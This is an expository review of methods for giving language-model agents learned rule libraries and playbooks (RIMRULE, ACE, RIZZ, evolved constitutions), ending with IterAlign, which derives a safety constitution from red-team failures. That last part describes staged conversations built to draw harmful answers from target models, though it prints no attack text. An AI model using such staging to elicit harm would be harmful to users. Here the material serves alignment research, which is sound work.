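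Some rare rules are also worth keeping. In the invented case, the formula deletes a rule that corrects only one failure, whether the rule reflects a quirk of that query or an unusual requirement that will matter again. *SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening agents' written skills, keeps every unique rule, even one that the text states only once, and does not merge rules that look identical but apply under incompatible conditions.

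### The price per token

The penalty for a rule isn't a real description length. Choosing one value from a list of 20 takes $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats, so a literal code would need about 36 nats for a 12-token rule. The data term for 100 failures can't exceed 69.3 nats. With a penalty as large as the literal code length, hardly any library would be worth having, so $\alpha$ has to be small.

Gao and colleagues choose the value of $\alpha$ that gives the best accuracy on the failure set after pruning, and they report stable performance over a wide range of values. Tuning a length penalty this way is reasonable, but the value of $\alpha$ doesn't come from MDL. Grünwald warns that simple versions of MDL risk becoming arbitrary, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another.

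Older programs that learned rules from tables of data had similar trouble. Quinlan's *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (1994) reported that a common way of applying MDL could choose theories that predicted poorly, and that a simple extra bias helped. His *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (1995) replaced this ad hoc fix with a new code, which slightly improved accuracy on 25 datasets.

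Pfahringer's *Compression-Based Pruning of Decision Lists* used a greedy search much like the one in *RIMRULE*, deleting rules or single conditions as long as the total length didn't rise. On some small datasets it deleted far too much. The error rate rose from 7.8% to 27.8% on a set of 683 soybean cases, and from 14.9% to 33.3% on 57 labour agreements. The datasets with more than 1,000 examples didn't have this problem.

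Pfahringer then multiplied the data term, as if there were more examples. On one of the small datasets, multiplying it by 10 was enough to eliminate the significant loss of accuracy. Finally, he dropped the explicit penalty for rule length. The pruned lists were still about half as long as the originals on most datasets, and their accuracy was never significantly worse. Much of the benefit evidently came from deleting rules that didn't help, which required little theory about how long a rule should be. *RIMRULE* learns from a few hundred failures, a size at which Pfahringer's original formula was unreliable.

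### Accuracy before and after compression

Gao and colleagues tested the method on ToolHop, a benchmark whose queries need several tool calls, and on part of BFCL, where the model usually needs one call but has more tools to choose from. Some test queries were drawn at random from the same mix as the training queries, and others required tools that never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of test queries that Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, got right.

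| Stage | ToolHop, random | ToolHop, new tools | ToolHop rules | BFCL, random | BFCL, new tools | BFCL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5 | 35.1 | 0 | 50.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
| All accepted rules | 27.6 | 42.1 | 72 | 54.8 | 47.6 | 151 |
| After compression | 31.1 | 43.1 | 67 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 121 |

On queries with new tools, most of the gain came before any compression (7.0 of the 8.0 points on ToolHop and 2.6 of the 3.5 on BFCL). Compression added the other 1.0 and 0.9 points, or about half a query out of 51 on ToolHop and a little over one out of 143 on BFCL. On ToolHop, the model without rules did better on the queries with new tools than on the random ones, so they were not as hard a test as the name "new tools" suggests.

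Compression seems to have mattered more on ToolHop's random queries, where it added 3.5 of the 4.6 points. That gain is only two or three of 70 queries, but it's still large for a step that removed five rules. Generalizing a rule, though, changes what it covers without changing the number of rules. Deleting five rules at random would be a useful control. If accuracy rose just as much, the choice of rules to delete wouldn't explain the gain.

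The compression method affected accuracy. Gao and colleagues also prompted a model to merge and rewrite the rules, without checking them against the failures. Accuracy on random BFCL queries was 52.1%, lower than with the uncompressed rules, and on ToolHop it was 27.5%, essentially unchanged. Rewriting accumulated text can lose detail, a problem known as context collapse, and this procedure had no step that would have detected the loss.

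Merging can work when the model has better information. *SKILL-KD* (2026) gives the rule writer a history of earlier edits and the runs behind them, so it can add new evidence to an existing rule. With this history, the library had 38 rules across five benchmarks instead of 85, and the average test score was 66.8 instead of 58.7. Nearly all of the reduction came from one spreadsheet benchmark, which had six rules instead of 50. The rules in the smaller library were wordy, at about 79 words each, so the library's total length shrank less than its rule count.

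*RIMRULE* also reports a much smaller experiment, with 90 training queries from a part of BFCL that involves longer conversations. The method learned four rules, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.1% on 60 random queries and from 46.0% to 60.0% on 50 queries with new tools. Compression kept two rules that are nearly the same, one telling the model to satisfy a process's preconditions before starting it and the other to complete an action's prerequisites before attempting it.

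### Finding the rules for a query

Gao and colleagues put only the rules most relevant to a query in the prompt, because irrelevant rules add noise. A model first converts the query and the available tools into the same fields as the rules. The system drops rules about tools or tool categories that aren't available, but always considers rules about breaking down requests. It then converts the fields to embeddings, ranks the remaining rules by similarity to the query and adds the top few to the prompt, written in English.

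With this method, accuracy on random queries was 31.1% on ToolHop and 56.6% on BFCL. Comparing the English text of the rules and queries instead gave 29.4% and 54.1%. The differences amount to about one query on ToolHop and four on BFCL, which is modest support for the method's added complexity.

The published rules show how much the fields can leave out. Four of the ten sample rules for BFCL have the same topic, situation, action and strength, but they give different advice:

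- use a general web search for information that isn't tied to recent events, not a news tool;
- use a help tool when the user wants an explanation, not one that carries out the operation;
- use a tool that supports filters when the user gives constraints;
- use a tool for browsing when the user is exploring options, not one that makes a booking.

The paper doesn't show the tool category for these rules, and the category may distinguish them. Without it, the system couldn't choose the rule about bookings over the others for a query about hotels.

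Other rules have oddly narrow labels. A rule to use only tool names that exist is useful everywhere, but its topic is "transportation". A rule to use the value the user gave instead of a default has the topic "database management". These labels probably come from the queries that produced the rules. Although the rules are worded generally, their labels may keep the system from finding them.

Retrieval can also return rules that conflict. One ToolHop rule requires the model to look up a relationship such as a paternal grandfather directly, without asking for the relatives in between. Another requires it to find a maternal grandfather by asking for the mother and then for her father. Both are marked as mandatory, and both would match the query about Viacheslav. The right choice depends on whether the tool can look up grandparents. A third rule includes this condition and requires intermediate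 steps when the tools don't support the relationship directly. Combining the three rules would fix the conflict, but the search can't do this because it can only delete or generalize rules.

### Using another model's rules

The rules are plain text, so one model can use rules that another learned. Gao and colleagues collected one library from Llama 3.2's failures and another from GPT-4o's, and tested each library with four models. The table shows accuracy on the random test queries.

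| Model using the rules | ToolHop: none | Llama 3.2's rules | GPT-4o's rules | BFCL: none | Llama 3.2's rules | GPT-4o's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 26.5 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Llama 4 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| o1-mini | 53.2 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 77.9 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. It fell only for GPT-4o on ToolHop with Llama 3.2's rules, from 58.1% to 57.4%. That is a difference of half a query out of 70, so these rules probably neither helped nor hurt GPT-4o. GPT-4o did improve with its own rules on the same queries, which is consistent with the two models making some different mistakes. It also started with more than twice as many right answers as Llama 3.2, so a bad rule could spoil more of them.

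Results for Llama 3.2 are mixed on whether it matters whose failures the rules come from. On ToolHop, it did equally well with the library from its own failures and the one from GPT-4o's. On BFCL, its own library raised its score by 6.5 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.3, even though GPT-4o is by far the stronger model.

Gao and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the rules capture patterns of failure that larger models still have. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may no longer fail in these ways. General advice would also transfer between models, and several of the published rules just advise breaking a request into steps or reading a tool's description carefully. Testing generic tips about tool use as a control would distinguish between these explanations.

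### Examples, prompt search and fine-tuning

The last comparison is with three other ways of using the same training data on Llama 3.2. The first retrieves solved examples similar to the query. The second, a prompt optimization method called SEE, evolves instructions and examples together into one prompt that is used for every query. The third, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on the correct traces.

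| Method | ToolHop, random | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL, random | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| SEE | 27.6 | 35.9 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Retrieved examples | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Rules | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.8 | 38.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning and rules | 50.0 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

The rules beat SEE in every setting, by 3 to 7 points. Retrieved examples came closer to the rules, and on ToolHop's random queries they beat the uncompressed rules, 29.9% to 27.6%. The rules beat examples most clearly on ToolHop's new tools, probably because an example shows how to call a particular tool, while a rule about family relationships doesn't depend on any particular tool.

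Fine-tuning was much better than rules in three of the four tests. On ToolHop's new tools, it scored 38.5% and rules scored 43.1%, a difference of only two or three queries. Adding rules to the fine-tuned model raised its score by 3.6 to 6.6 points in every test. Rules also raised GPT-4o's score by 2.1 to 2.6 points in each test when it used its built-in support for calling tools. For a company that can afford to fine-tune, the rules look like a cheap addition to training, but a poor replacement unless the company's tools change often.

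## Keeping a growing playbook without losing detail

RIMRULE gained a little accuracy by deleting rules from its library. Zhang, Hu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite in *Agentic Context Engineering* (October 2025). They think a library should mostly grow, because a model that keeps tidying its notes eventually throws out something useful. Their system, ACE, stores lessons in a playbook, a long list of short entries that an agent reads before each task.

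A growing playbook can lose detail in at least two ways. Brevity bias is the tendency of prompt optimizers to settle on short, generic instructions. In one software-testing project, for example, repeated optimization kept producing nearly the same instruction, which was to write tests that check whether methods behave as expected. Context collapse happens when a model has to rewrite a long accumulated text and replaces it with a much shorter summary, losing most of the detail in one step.

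### The collapse on AppWorld

Zhang and colleagues observed a collapse in ACE's predecessor, which Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, designed to give a model a memory that lasts from one question to the next. After answering question $x_i$ with $\hat{y}_i$, the model acts as curator of the memory $M_i$. It judges its own answer without seeing the right one and writes the whole memory again:

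$$M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

This can work very well when a single trick solves every problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the method's instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with a version of the memory that also retrieved similar past questions. Early on, GPT-4o wrote a short program to try every combination, then saved it for reuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and only improved from 12% to 14%.

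AppWorld is a harder test of memory. It simulates everyday apps for payments, music, files and so on, and an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates them. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet there and recorded what happened at one rewrite:

| Memory | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.7% |
| Step 60, before the rewrite | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Step 61, after the rewrite | 122 | 57.1% |

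These percentages fit a test of 168 tasks, which would mean the agent solved 16 fewer after the rewrite. With the full 18,282 tokens, it had solved only five more than with no memory. Lost information can't fully explain why the agent did worse with the short summary than with no memory, since it has even less information without one. Perhaps the summary was misleading, or the agent relied too much on a cheatsheet that was now almost empty. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case study and don't report how often such collapses happen.

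### One entry at a time

ACE divides the work among three roles, which the same model plays in the main experiments. The Generator attempts a task. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, and writes a diagnosis. The Curator turns the diagnosis into a few new entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the playbook. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, writes this as

$$\mathcal{P}_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(\mathcal{P}_t, \Delta_t)$$

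where $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the playbook and $\Delta_t$ is the set of edits. The model writes only $\Delta_t$, so it can't erase an old entry by forgetting to copy it. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, one for the times it was helpful and one for the times it was harmful. The program also compares the embeddings of entries and merges near-duplicates.

The prompts for ACE include a worked example in which an agent must add up the money its user has sent to roommates since 1 January. The agent looks for payments with words like "rent" in the description and gets a total of 79 instead of the correct 1,068. The Reflector concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone app's contacts. The Curator adds an entry telling agents always to identify people from the proper app, never from payment descriptions.

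On a later task about roommates, the Generator reads this entry along with the rest of the playbook, and the Reflector then tags the entry as helpful, harmful or neutral. Suppose the contacts still include a roommate who has moved out, and the agent sends him a bill. The Reflector could tag the entry as harmful, and the Curator could add a new one telling agents to check that roommates share the user's address. The old entry would keep its wording because the published Curator prompts only allow adding entries. Merging and filtering are supposed to clean up the playbook later. However, *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's released code only appends entries and doesn't prune them effectively, so its experiments with ACE capped the playbook at 100 entries.

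The roommate example also gave ACE some help on AppWorld. The instructions for both the Reflector and the Curator include it, along with a second example about fetching every page of a list of results. The ordinary agent's instructions mention both points briefly, but those for ACE's rule writers present them as finished lessons.

### Results with and without labels

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1. Besides AppWorld, they included FiNER, in which the model assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial reports, and Formula, which requires financial calculations. Each AppWorld figure is the average of four scores, for single tasks and groups of related tasks on a normal and a harder test. "Offline" means the system learned from training tasks before the test, and "online" means it learned as it worked through the test.

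| Method | Correct answers while learning | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Solved examples | Yes | 46.0 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| GEPA | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, online | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

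ACE beats GEPA by a large margin on AppWorld and Formula. The online comparison on AppWorld gives ACE an advantage, because its score of 59.5 comes from a run that started with a playbook learned offline. Without that playbook, ACE scored 56.1, which cuts its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet from 7.6 points to 4.2.

It's also doubtful that brevity bias explains GEPA's low score. The GEPA prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for AppWorld is very specific. It tells the agent to put files from March in a folder called Rome and files from April in one called Santorini, and to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill." These seem to come from single tasks, which looks more like overfitting than brevity bias.

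Learning without the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent can still see whether its code ran. On FiNER, nearly all of the offline gain disappeared, and online learning without the answers left the model 3.4 points worse than with no playbook. As with the companies in TREC, a model can't work out a dataset's labelling conventions by looking at its own guesses. Formula kept most of its gain, possibly because the model can check its own calculations.

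Zhang and colleagues warn that misleading signals can fill a playbook with bad advice. The loss on FiNER didn't recur with the three other models they tried, which gained 1.1 to 3.9 points from online learning without labels. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost accuracy on FiNER with all four models.

In another test, the Reflector was told to give harmful advice. Doing so at every step reduced accuracy on FiNER to 66.7%, four points below the model without a playbook. Doing so at one step in five reduced it to 76.1%, compared with 78.3% normally. So the method tolerates a fair amount of bad advice if most of the rest comes from correct answers.

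### What the small edits contribute

The best evidence against rewriting the playbook comes from a version of ACE without incremental edits. It completed 67.3% of tasks on the normal AppWorld test, compared with 76.2% for standard ACE and 63.7% for the agent without a playbook. Rewriting therefore lost about 15 of the 21 tasks that standard ACE gained over the agent without a playbook.

The other parts matter less. A version that had no separate Reflector and saw each training task once averaged 55.1 on AppWorld. Adding the Reflector raised this to 56.8, and repeating the training tasks raised it to 59.4. The simplest version therefore achieved three quarters of the 17-point gain over the plain agent. Small differences like these may be partly due to chance. On FiNER, for example, ACE scored 77.0%, 73.9% and 78.6% when the similarity required for merging entries was 50%, 70% and 90%, and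 there is no obvious reason for the dip at 70%.

ACE learns faster than GEPA and uses fewer tokens. On AppWorld it took 2.6 hours compared with 15 for GEPA, and in a separate count it used 39 million input tokens to GEPA's 204 million. GEPA used about two thirds of its tokens to test candidate prompts on validation tasks. ACE skips this step, so part of the saving comes from accepting untested entries. Zhang and colleagues also claim that ACE needs 75% fewer attempts, but their detailed table lists 43% more attempts for ACE than for GEPA, perhaps because they counted attempts differently there.

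Using ACE's playbook costs more than using GEPA's prompt, because ACE processed about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, more than twice as many as GEPA. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this caching cut ACE's input cost by 83%. But GEPA's prompt also stays the same from task to task, so caching would reduce its cost too.

### Playbooks that do harm

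Keeping every entry also keeps the bad ones. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tested playbooks that agents wrote for themselves with ACE, and counted a playbook as harmful if the agent scored more than five points lower with it than with no playbook. One playbook raised the score of a model with 27 billion weights from 74.9% to 97.5% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. Others were harmful, but a new playbook grown with the same model on the same tasks wasn't always harmful too. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a single playbook, including most of those above.

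In three of the four settings where the first playbook was harmful, it remained harmful after the researchers used the agent's own helpful and harmful tags to cut it to 40% of its length. An agent can tag an entry as helpful because it succeeded after reading the entry, even though it would have succeeded anyway. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* therefore recommends growing several playbooks, choosing between them on fresh practice tasks, and measuring how each part affects success.

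A growing playbook doesn't protect finished work either. In *SpecForge* (2026), ACE helped a system write descriptions of how the parts of a program behave, and the system rewrote all the descriptions whenever the playbook changed. One round lowered its score from 0.670 to 0.604 by spoiling two descriptions that had been entirely correct. The score reached 0.717 two rounds later. Over the whole run, the "helpful" count of one playbook entry rose from zero to seven.

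### Rules for one task that harm another

Some entries are good advice for the wrong task. A rule to reply with a single number helps on arithmetic tests and ruins a request for an explanation. Interference is the harm that rules for one kind of task do to another. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rules learned from two kinds of task, and $A_1$ is accuracy on new cases of the first kind, then the interference with the first kind is

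$$I_1 = A_1(R_1) - A_1(R_1 \cup R_2)$$

A negative value means that the second set of rules helped.

Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, try to reduce interference by dividing the memory into branches. When a query arrives, a model gives it a label with two parts, such as "complete-code-snippet/numpy-array". The system looks for a branch with the same first part and a similar second part. If the meanings of the second parts aren't close enough, it compares their words $T_1$ and $T_2$:

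$$J = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

It reuses the branch if $J$ is at least 0.4 and otherwise creates a new one. "numpy-array" and "numpy-matrix" share one of three distinct words, so they would get separate branches.

Each branch stores successful answers, if-then rules drawn from them, and specific mistakes. After every answer, a verifier scores the result, and the system stores an answer as a success only if the score is high enough. When the system looks for rules, it multiplies each rule's similarity to the query by a factor that depends on its helpful uses $H$ and harmful uses $A$:

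$$\min\big(3,\ \max(0.3,\ 1 + 0.3(H - A))\big)$$

A rule with three more harmful uses than helpful ones has already reached the minimum factor of 0.3. Further failures don't lower the factor, so a bad rule that closely matches a query can still get into the prompt.

Goel and colleagues describe playbooks at three levels: local ones for single branches, family ones for related branches, and a global one for everything. They say a rule should move up only after it has repeatedly proved useful, and that a broad promotion should require evidence from several branches. This would be a sensible guard against interference, but they don't specify how many successes or branches a rule needs, and they don't test the effect of promotion. Their formal description also has no family or global playbook. In it, the system can retrieve successful examples and rules from any branch and keeps only mistakes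 local, so a rule can reach other kinds of task without being promoted.

They tested RIZZ with Claude Haiku 4.5 on four benchmarks. StreamBench mixes medical diagnosis, programming and general questions. TRACE has eight tasks, LongMemEval-S asks about past conversations, and τ-Bench simulates customer service. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | No memory | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
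| StreamBench | 60.1 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
| TRACE | 63.7 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
| LongMemEval-S | 20.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-Bench | 35.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

ACE's very low scores on the first three are weak evidence about interference. Its playbook grew so large that the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, and many queries returned an error. On the diagnosis questions, the scoring program took the first number in each reply as the answer, and ACE's replies often began with a number from the patient's history. ACE chose the right diagnosis in about 70% of the replies that Goel and colleagues checked by hand, but received credit for only 9%. τ-Bench gives a cleaner comparison. Its scores are consistent with a total of 165 tasks, with RIZZ completing 66, ACE 61 and the agent without memory 58.

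To see how much the branches contribute, Goel and colleagues put everything into a single branch. With GPT-4o-mini on a sample of TRACE, the score fell from 50.5% to 48.5%. Leaving the stored rules and examples out of the prompt lowered the score to 43.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a memory. Three runs of the full system on a slightly smaller sample differed by up to 1.5 points, so the 2-point gain from separating the branches is barely larger than ordinary variation.

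Too much separation can also hurt performance. On a set of programming questions, RIZZ split the queries among about 40 branches, most with fewer than ten examples. It scored 46.7%, compared with 53.6% without memory. Merging the branches by programming library didn't help, so fragmentation may not fully explain the lower score.

### Putting rules in order of priority

Even rules for the same task can conflict, as RIMRULE's rules about grandparents did. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) gives every rule an explicit priority, and when several apply, an agent should follow the one with the highest.

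Their agents live on a six-by-six grid. Two teams of three gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects, and every ten turns the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least. A constitution's score is

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the completed share of the projects, $V$ is the share of agents that survive and $C$ measures attacks and thefts. Four of the six agents are always eliminated, so the highest possible score is 0.6. A model rewrote the constitution over 30 rounds, using the results of each simulation.

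The best constitution had seven rules. The first told agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needed, and the sixth allowed them to announce a tile with at least two needed resources. An agent carrying wood when it found such a tile would therefore deposit the wood before announcing the tile. This constitution averaged 0.556 over ten runs. A list that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a description of the game scored 0.332, and a list telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Agents given that last list spent 62% of their actions on communicating and sharing, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules.

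Kumar and colleagues credit strict ordering with part of this improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ordering. Claude's list was also in priority order, and the paper's appendix gives the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules priorities 1 to 3, although it describes them as having equal weight. The evolved rules are also much more specific than the others. Testing the same seven rules in a shuffled order, and with no order, would show what the priorities contribute.

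The high score, a reported 91% completion, is hard to reconcile with the description of the game. The projects need 300 units of material, and an agent gathers one unit per turn. With the eliminations, the agents have 180 turns in total, so they could gather at most 180 units.

When rules are ordered to maximize a score, their order reflects what the score rewards. The evolved list puts survival second and avoiding conflict last. The agents didn't attack each other in these runs, but if the two rules conflicted, survival would take priority.

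### Compression or accumulation

The results for RIMRULE and ACE conflict less than their advice does. RIMRULE checks each edit against known failures, while context collapse happens when a model rewrites the whole context without a check. RIMRULE also tested unchecked rewriting, which did worse than its search, and this agrees with ACE's experiment on AppWorld. ACE also removes duplicates. It scored 78.6% on FiNER with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with 100,000, so most of the larger limit was unnecessary, at least on that dataset.

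How much detail a playbook needs probably depends mostly on the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues say that short instructions are often better for HotpotQA, and that the Game of 24 may need only one rule. But an agent in AppWorld needs many unrelated facts that no general principle can replace, such as whether a function returns full records or only their identifiers. FiNER's 139 labels seem to require similar detail, but SAGE's 12,000-token prompt for the same dataset transferred poorly, so more detail isn't automatically better even there.

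RIMRULE retrieves only a few rules for the target model per query, so a useless rule in a long library does little harm unless it is retrieved. ACE puts the whole playbook in the prompt and leaves the model to find the relevant entries. This avoids missing a rule because of a bad label, but it also includes every bad entry in every task. MAC also shows the model its whole list, but limits its length.

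A playbook can grow only as far as the model's context length allows, and the practical limit may be lower than the official one. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a study of 18 models whose usable context was much smaller than advertised. A length limit also has to be enforced. Goel and colleagues found that ACE states its limit only in the prompt, and that the playbook grew past 130,000 tokens when the limit was 80,000.

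A direct comparison would start from one pool of entries that a single model wrote from one set of failures. Researchers would test the full pool against versions shortened by merging duplicates, by RIMRULE's search, by a model's free rewrite and, as a control, by deleting entries at random. They would need to test each version at several lengths, both with retrieval and with all its entries in the prompt. The test tasks should include rare situations, where losing a detail would hurt performance, and tasks the model could already do, where a bad entry would lower its score. Since two playbooks grown in the same way can have opposite effects, researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several pools.

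## Discovering a constitution from red-team failures

ACE and RIMRULE learn mostly from tasks with a right answer or a visible result, such as code that fails to run. Harmfulness can't be checked that way. IterAlign, which Chen and colleagues introduced in March 2024, therefore uses one OpenAI model to flag bad answers and another to write rules about them. It then has the target model revise its answers to follow the rules, and fine-tunes the model on the revisions.

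Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid human ratings and a handwritten constitution, so IterAlign needs only a target model, a collection of red-team questions and access to the two OpenAI models.

### One pass through the loop

The questions came from three public collections. The largest, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, has 38,961 transcripts of people trying to draw harmful output from an assistant. HarmfulQA has 1,960 questions on ten topics, and DangerousQA has 200 questions that an older OpenAI model wrote. Each run of IterAlign uses one collection and goes through it in batches:

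1. The system places each question in a staged conversation that makes a harmful reply more likely, and the target model answers.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo labels each answer positive or negative.
3. GPT-4 reads the negative answers and the questions that produced them, and proposes rules.
4. The target model checks its answer against each rule, in random order, and revises it where needed.
5. The system fine-tunes the target model on the revised answers.

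If $y$ is a revised answer to question $x$, with word pieces $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

which makes each piece of the revised answer more likely given what comes before it. The rules affect training only through these answers. Any other way of getting the same answers would train the same model.

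The updated model then attempts the next batch. If GPT-3.5-turbo finds nothing wrong in a batch, the system skips the fine-tuning. In one run, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, answered the hh-rlhf questions, and 81 batches contained failures. Chen and colleagues report that most fine-tuning happens early, after which the judge rarely finds anything to correct.

GPT-4 writes rules but no answers for the target model to copy, so it influences the target model only through those rules. IterAlign therefore depends less on a stronger model than methods that train on the stronger model's answers. But GPT-4 receives only the failures that GPT-3.5-turbo flags. Chen and colleagues expect the stronger model's safety to limit what their method can achieve, but GPT-3.5-turbo's weaker judgment may limit it just as much.

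The instructions to both OpenAI models are also vague. GPT-3.5-turbo must rate "the quality of the language" as positive or negative, but is not told that the purpose is to find harmful answers. GPT-4's instructions begin the same way, then require "very specific" rules if the rating is negative. Neither model has to explain what went wrong, so IterAlign produces no written diagnosis to check, and readers can only infer one from the rules.

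### What GPT-4 wrote

For Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 wrote five rules at iteration 0. They tell the assistant not to support harmful, unethical or illegal actions, to put the safety of all living beings first, to promote peaceful and respectful interactions, to give legal, ethical and helpful information, and not to encourage violence or cruelty. The mentions of cruelty and living beings may mean that one of the questions was about animals. GPT-4 could have written the rest of the list without seeing any failures.

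Such broad rules may also be hard for models to follow. Three of the five are abstract positive goals, which Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest are harder for models than specific prohibitions. In their study, models fine-tuned with Anthropic's principles did better on safety principles that discourage unwanted behaviour.

At iteration 61, GPT-4 wrote that the assistant should never support illegal activities, harm to others or unethical behaviour, and should put everyone's safety first. This repeats the list from iteration 0. Chen and colleagues say that general rules appear early and more specialized ones later, because fine-tuning fixes the general problems first. This late, general rule doesn't fit that explanation. Either the earlier rounds hadn't fixed the most basic failures, or GPT-4 tends to write this rule whatever the failure.

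The rules from iteration 78 are more specialized. They tell the assistant to calculate accurately, double-check its calculations and give correct answers to equations. Vicuna had probably made a mistake in arithmetic, and GPT-3.5-turbo marked it as negative because its instructions were about quality in general. The diagnosis is probably correct, but it identifies only the wrong answer and not the faulty step, which a useful rule about the $40 shirt would have to identify.

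Arithmetic advice in a safety constitution does little harm by itself. The revised answer is a bigger concern because IterAlign has no answer key to check it against. If Vicuna replaced one wrong total with another and GPT-3.5-turbo didn't flag the error, IterAlign would train the model on the new mistake. Filtering the rules by topic wouldn't fully solve this, and IterAlign would also have to drop the revised answer or check the calculation with a program.

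The larger Vicuna-13B got a different list at iteration 0: avoid repetitive thoughts, don't favour any agenda or organization, respect people's autonomy, and avoid hidden motives and manipulation. These rules read like criticism of a character in the staged conversation rather than of advice given to a user, so GPT-4 may have been responding to flaws in the attack as well as in the answer.

At iteration 37, GPT-4 wrote an evaluation of the text instead of a rule. The published entry begins "The message is neutral as it is an internal thought". GPT-4 then explained that the message contained nothing harmful or unethical, and added that the assistant should be unbiased. GPT-4 was supposed to propose rules only if it rated the text negative, but it rated this one neutral. The text could only have reached GPT-4 if GPT-3.5-turbo had rated it negative.

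When the two models disagree, there may have been no failure to correct. A program could have dropped the case, or at least rejected an entry that begins with a verdict instead of an instruction. IterAlign has neither check, so the comment went into the constitution.

### Gains and losses on six models

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of model, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Llama-2 is Meta's basic model for predicting text, and Llama-2-chat is the version Meta trained further with over a million human judgements. Vicuna is a Llama model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations shared by users, without preference training. All these models are several generations old.

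The main test, BIG-bench HHH Eval, checks whether the model prefers the better of two answers to a question. The questions cover harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and a mixed category called "other". The published scores are consistent with 58, 59, 61 and 43 questions respectively, or 221 in total, so one answer changes the score in any of the first three categories by about 1.7 percentage points. The table converts the overall scores to numbers of correct answers and corrects one published error.

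| Model | Before IterAlign | After, hh-rlhf | After, HarmfulQA | After, DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 149 | 163 | 153 (corrected) | 154 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 173 | 179 | 181 | 179 |
| Vicuna-7B | 166 | 180 | 172 | 172 |
| Llama-2-13B | 164 | 172 | 166 | 164 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 184 | 184 | 185 | 184 |
| Vicuna-13B | 167 | 169 | 168 | 167 |

Vicuna-7B improved most clearly. With hh-rlhf, its harmlessness score rose from 0.793 to 0.931, or eight more correct answers out of 58. Llama-2-7B gained nine correct answers on harmlessness, or 15.5 points, with the same questions. No harmlessness gain in the results matches the improvement of up to 13.5% claimed in the paper's abstract.

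Some of these gains came with losses on other measures. As Llama-2-7B became more harmless, its helpfulness fell from 0.678 to 0.644, a drop of two questions. With HarmfulQA, Llama-2-13B gained seven questions on harmlessness but lost a total of eight on honesty and helpfulness. Its honesty fell from 0.738 to 0.656 and its helpfulness from 0.763 to 0.712.

Losses like these were uncommon. Across the 18 runs, harmlessness rose in 13 and fell in one, while helpfulness fell in two and honesty in one. But Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model and collection only once because repeating the fine-tuning was too expensive. A second run could easily reverse a change of one or two questions, and even the loss of five honesty questions may not recur.

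The larger models barely changed. In eight of their nine runs, the total score changed by no more than two questions. With DangerousQA, all three models scored the same in every category as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less well aligned at the start, so red teaming reveals more to correct. It's also possible that the judge flagged so few of the larger models' answers to the 200 DangerousQA questions that there was hardly any fine-tuning.

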